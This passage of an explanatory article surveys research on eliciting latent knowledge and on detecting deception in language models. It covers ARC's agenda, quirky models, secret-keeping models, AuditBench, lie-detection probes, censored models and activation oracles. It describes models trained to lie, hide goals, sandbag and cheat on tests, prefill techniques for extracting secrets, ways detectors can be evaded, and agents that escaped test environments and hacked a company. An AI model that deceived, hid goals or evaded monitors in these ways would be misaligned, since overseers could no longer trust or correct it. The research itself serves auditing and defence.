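The principle is plausible but far from certain. Mathematicians can give convincing informal reasons for many statements that they can't prove. Christiano, Neyman and Xu estimated that they could give such reasons for more than 75% of a list of unsolved problems in number theory, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously. The possible exception that most worries Matolcsi is the Hadamard conjecture, about square grids of 1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular to one another. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but he and his colleagues couldn't find a simple reason. ARC is therefore more or less committed to the view that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the reason, which he calls an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda.

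ARC's 2025 goal of competing with sampling makes the principle easier to test. ARC's overview illustrates the goal with the numbers up to $2^{30}$, each scored +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1. Sampling would estimate the average over all the numbers as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate treats the scores as balanced and unrelated, so it is $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004. ARC claims that if this presumption is wrong, there is an argument that explains why, and the estimator could use that argument to correct its estimate.

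In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says explanations very likely exist for all computational phenomena, including the behaviour of trained networks. He thinks the risk is that we may not find them. For example, anyone can measure how often a language model solves a certain kind of maths problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works. In physics and mathematics, people have usually managed to explain what they could at first only measure.

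Anomaly detection is now a smaller part of the Alignment Research Center's plan. In an earlier post, the center considered it plausible that a program could check whether an explanation covers a particular output, and expected significant progress within six months. Its 2026 overview lists anomaly detection as optional. The overview's author, who speaks only for himself, writes that nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture and that he can't explain how it would work. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but the work is "mostly on the back burner" while they try to understand why models predict well at all.

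## What experiments on trained models show

Nobody has confirmed a malign predictor, so researchers test elicitation methods on models they have trained to give false answers or hide something. They know the truth in these settings, so they can check whether a method recovers it. They call these models "model organisms", after the animals biologists breed to study disease.

### Early tests

Many of these methods use a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to an output). In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels for which statements are true. It searches the activations for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to about one. A second term in the objective keeps the probe from assigning 50% to every statement. Because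 the training uses no labels, the probe can't learn human labeling mistakes.

However, a person's beliefs also have this property, since someone who believes a statement rejects its negation. The probe may therefore find what a person believes instead of what is true. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with prompts that mentioned a character's opinion. Their probes often predicted the opinion rather than the answer to the question, much as a human simulator would. The method also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so someone has to use a few known answers to decide. Fabien Roger found in 2023 that this step alone gave some random probes a high score.

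A benchmark that Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues published the same year is closer to the SmartVault. It consists of stories that include a fallible measurement of some outcome. A detector trains on trusted cases, where the measurement matches the truth, and then has to find the cases where the two differ. But *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody trained these models to know the true outcome. If a detector fails, it may be because the model didn't know what happened.

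### Models that answer in two ways

To make sure there was knowledge to elicit, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a result if it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one. Given 25 + 32 = 67, the model should answer "false" for Alice and "true" for Bob. They trained 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

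Mallen and colleagues trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. A probe trained only on Alice prompts might have learned to report either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output, because the two coincide in training. The SmartVault's training set is ambiguous in the same way.

They scored the probes by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. They then worked out how much of the truth a probe had recovered:

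$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{AUROC}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers to Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers to Alice's.

The best method recovered a widely quoted 89% of this gap on questions about as hard as those in training. In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method then recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. This test matters more for ELK because people can only label questions they can answer.

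Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues chose the layer using only the kind of data the probe had trained on, so they didn't need to know the truth about Bob's prompts. Contrast-consistent search did worse than the methods that used labels. It recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, although learning from unlabelled questions was supposed to be its advantage.

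Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector trained without any examples from Bob. It collects the outputs of probes on every layer and measures how far they are from the usual pattern for Alice's easy questions. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, but this score doesn't show what the detector was responding to.

### Detecting anomalies without the name as a clue

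In the original task, every normal prompt contained Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob, so a detector could score well by reacting to an unfamiliar name rather than to how the model reached its answer. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 names for each character. Detectors were trained on prompts with four of the Alice-like names and tested on prompts with names they hadn't seen. With a standard detector on Mistral 7B, the extra names improved detection only on the modular addition questions and often made it much worse on the others.

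Among detectors trained only on trusted examples, the best averaged an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. Letting detectors also use unlabelled test questions raised these figures to 0.94 and 0.79, but a developer who wants to catch a model's first betrayal won't have any such questions.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. The detectors averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on Llama's arithmetic questions, but between 0.42 and 0.53 on its other questions, which is about as good as guessing. In some of those cases Llama hadn't learned to treat the two characters differently, so there was nothing to detect. But it had learned to for questions about city populations and review sentiment, and most detectors still did badly on those. Two models are too few to establish that more capable models are harder to check.

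Most of these detectors measure whether a network's activations are statistically unusual, which is much simpler than checking whether an explanation of normal behaviour covers an output. Johnston and colleagues also tried measuring how strongly different parts of the network affected the answer. This worked less well overall but sometimes picked up a weak signal where the activation-based detectors did no better than chance. They conclude that simple detectors may be useful when the stakes are low but aren't ready for when the stakes are high.

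### Getting a model to give up a secret

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to conceal something, which the quirky models were not trained to do. They trained it to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appears nowhere in the prompt or the training data, but they could recover it both by prompting the model and by examining its activations.

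Their follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), adds a model that follows a coded instruction without revealing it, and another that behaves as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, has to guess each model's secret.

The most effective technique was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Another effective technique was to have the model write the user's next message, because its training in secrecy applied mainly to its own replies. With either technique, the auditor identified the coded instruction or the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Neither worked well on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed it. Asking for the word in another language helped.

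Examining the activations also improved the auditor's guesses, but by less. The model can refuse a direct request for the secret without using that information, so its activations may contain no trace of it.

In an earlier draft, according to a footnote, the models that kept a word or the user's gender secret had trained on very little besides their secrets, which biased their activations towards those secrets. This made white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, look unrealistically good at finding the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

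### Audits without a hint about the secret

In those tests, the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave the auditor a harder task in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in a large Llama model, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They produced 56 models by planting each behaviour with either example conversations or documents that described it, then using one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

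An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another AI to write many different passages for the model to continue as plain text, raised the success rate to 58%. Adding a direction meant to increase honesty to the model's activations lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the model then confessed to faults it didn't have.

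The results depended heavily on how the model was trained. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training against confession, the same tools did slightly worse than conversation alone. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and nine of the twelve additional tools lowered the investigator's success rate.

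A tool could find good evidence without helping the investigator. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A tool correctly identified features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. People may be better at interpreting these clues. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier audit in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective.

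These numbers may overstate how well the tools would work on a real case. Narrow fine-tuning changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model, and behaviour that developed gradually throughout training might be more spread out.

### Whether the model is lying at all

A lie detector needs examples of lies, and a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. ARC's requirement that the model know better is the same condition. A model trained to say the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the sentence automatically. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

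*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported promising results for probes that detect deception. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but were 70–80% accurate above 7 billion and over 90% accurate on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The paper also reported between 20 and nearly 100 directions in the activations that carried information about deception, so a detector that uses only one may miss information in the others. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports a clearer failure, in which internal features labelled as deception did not prevent strategic lying. Either the labels were poor or the lying depended on computations spread across many features.

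Cooney and colleagues trained 13 reasoning models to hide something and checked that the models' written reasoning mentioned it. A model trained to treat the user as female, for example, might deny knowing the user's gender when asked, but write "I went to the bakery" in French with the feminine form of the verb. On new kinds of questions, their better version of this model used the trained gender in 78% of cases.

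They then compared detectors on these models and on models prompted to lie. Two of the detectors were probes, one trained on short factual statements and the other on replies to "did you lie?". Another used a model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, where balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
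|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on factual statements | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe trained on factual statements still tended to give lies higher scores than honest answers (AUROC 0.75). But Cooney and colleagues had set the cutoff using ordinary conversations, and it no longer separated lies from honest answers. A developer who doesn't already have examples of a model's lies would face the same problem. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how an influential 2025 study had set its cutoff. Correcting it reduced the share of lies detected from at least 96% to about 73%.

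An AI judge that read the models' reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This result is partly circular, because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They think current detectors might contribute to a wider audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Better probes and a simple baseline

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven of the same kinds of hidden behaviour. They trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts, most of which contained or denied a falsehood that anyone could spot from the rest of the transcript. They then tested whether the probes could detect a lie about a hidden goal, which nobody can spot from the transcript alone. Their strongest probes took input from several layers and many tokens at once.

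Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on eight models, including one they trained themselves. Its AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with beliefs about gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at maths. The median was 0.908. These scores are not directly comparable with the balanced accuracies above. The researchers also kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning.

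Another method was to ask the model whether it had responded truthfully and compare the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The median AUROC was 0.913, slightly higher than the probe's. The probes may therefore be detecting something close to the model's inclination to admit the lie. This is useful when a model lies but is still inclined to admit it, but nobody knows whether it would help with a model that had learned to control that inclination.

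Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was right about the maths model, because the model may not have believed it had a hidden goal when they asked. The AUROC rose to 0.93 after they showed the model an example of its own bad behaviour. They also checked this with another method. Their explanation is plausible, but no experiment could count against the probe if researchers could always explain a failure by saying the model had no such belief.

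One model, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves, steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so. It behaves normally with other users. The probe caught 94% of the model's lies to business customers while wrongly flagging 2% of honest denials. When the model denied the goal to other users, the probe flagged only 2% of those denials at the same cutoff. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for these users, and that this persona doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, an auditor who talked to the model as an ordinary user would learn very little about the goal.

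Even with the error rates measured for business customers, the probe would raise many false alarms if lies were rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 denials are lies. The probe would catch 94 of them and also flag about 2,000 honest denials, so only one alarm in 22 would be real.

### Censored models

Several models developed in China make false statements about politically sensitive subjects that they appear to know about, and these lies come from the models' developers rather than from the researchers who study them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that asking such a model to classify its own answer detects these lies well. Probes are an alternative that takes little compute. General honesty training made a model slightly better at judging its own answers in one case but not in another.

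Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on 90 questions of this kind. On every model except the smallest, all their probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98. They used only answers that an AI judge rated almost certainly true or almost certainly false, which excluded the ambiguous ones. The censored models are more realistic than the ones with planted secrets because their behaviour came from a developer's full training process. But that behaviour wasn't aimed at evading a probe, and people already knew the answers to the questions.

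### Models that describe activations

A probe usually answers a single yes-or-no question, while an activation oracle is a language model trained to answer any question about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a method that puts the activations into the oracle's prompt in place of ordinary words, followed by a question in English. The oracle is trained on tasks with known answers, such as predicting the text around an activation or answering questions about the other model's instructions. It is then tested on different subjects, including secret words that a model has learned to hide.

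In ELK terms, an activation oracle is a reporter, and it has the same weakness as any reporter trained only on easy questions. Oracles can still be useful. In AuditBench, an investigator whose only tool was conversation discovered one group of models' hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with an oracle, but in 15 when another AI instead wrote many openings for the models' replies.

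Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) list several problems with activation oracles in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. Oracles can be vague or make things up. They may also reconstruct the other model's input text and answer from that, so an answer that seems to reveal the model's thoughts may come only from its prompt. Better training made oracles easier to use but only marginally more capable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. Oracles may also fail to mention something present in the activations, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines such blind spots for particular concepts. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead describes training a second persona inside the model to report on it, so no outside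 model has to interpret the activations.

Natural language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, one part of the system describes an activation in English, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards a close reconstruction. But the two parts could develop a private code, so a description could allow a close reconstruction without meaning what it appears to mean to a reader. ARC raised the same kind of objection to contest entries in which a reporter could hide information in its choice of words.

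In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions help people audit a model, for example by revealing that a hint had misled it or that it had made something up. All their measures improved early in training, but longer training made some of the auditing results worse. This would happen if the descriptions became better for reconstruction but less informative for people, though there could be other reasons.

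### Behaviour that nobody planted

Some evidence suggests that networks learn internal optimization without anyone designing it. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found that the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, represents likely future moves, and that in some positions these representations strongly affect the move it chooses. In positions with a single best line of play, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

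Leela's lookahead makes it more plausible that a predictor could contain a learned optimizer. But Leela looks ahead to find good chess moves, which its training rewarded, and nothing suggests that it chooses moves to influence the people who consult it.

Some recent incidents look more hostile. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite cases in which AI agents escaped their test environments, hacked companies and tried to mislead people. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on one such case, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers.

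Nobody planted that behaviour, and it resembles that of the planner that might interfere with whoever scores its answers. But agents that only wanted a high score might also try to understand how the test works, so the behaviour doesn't show that they had been performing well in order to gain influence over later decisions. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that there are none, because a malign predictor would forecast accurately until it had a reason not to.

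### How to read a positive result

Anyone who reads that a method has recovered a model's hidden knowledge can ask:

1. Who planted the behaviour? If the researchers did, check how much unrelated data they included in training, and whether the method works on behaviour planted in other ways. Check too that the model holds the belief it is supposed to be hiding. A result on a censored model is stronger in this respect because someone else trained the behaviour in.
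2. Did anyone train the model against the detector? Training a model not to confess doesn't teach it to get past a probe. Cooney and colleagues didn't train any models against their detectors, and they consider this an important next step. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave found in 2025 that using a lie detector in training can make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector.
3. Did the test questions have known answers? They nearly always do, since researchers couldn't otherwise score the method. Check whether they kept those answers out of the detector's training, and whether the test questions were harder than the training questions. Also check where the answers came from, because a detector that reads a model's reasoning has an unfair advantage if the researchers used the same reasoning to decide which statements were lies.
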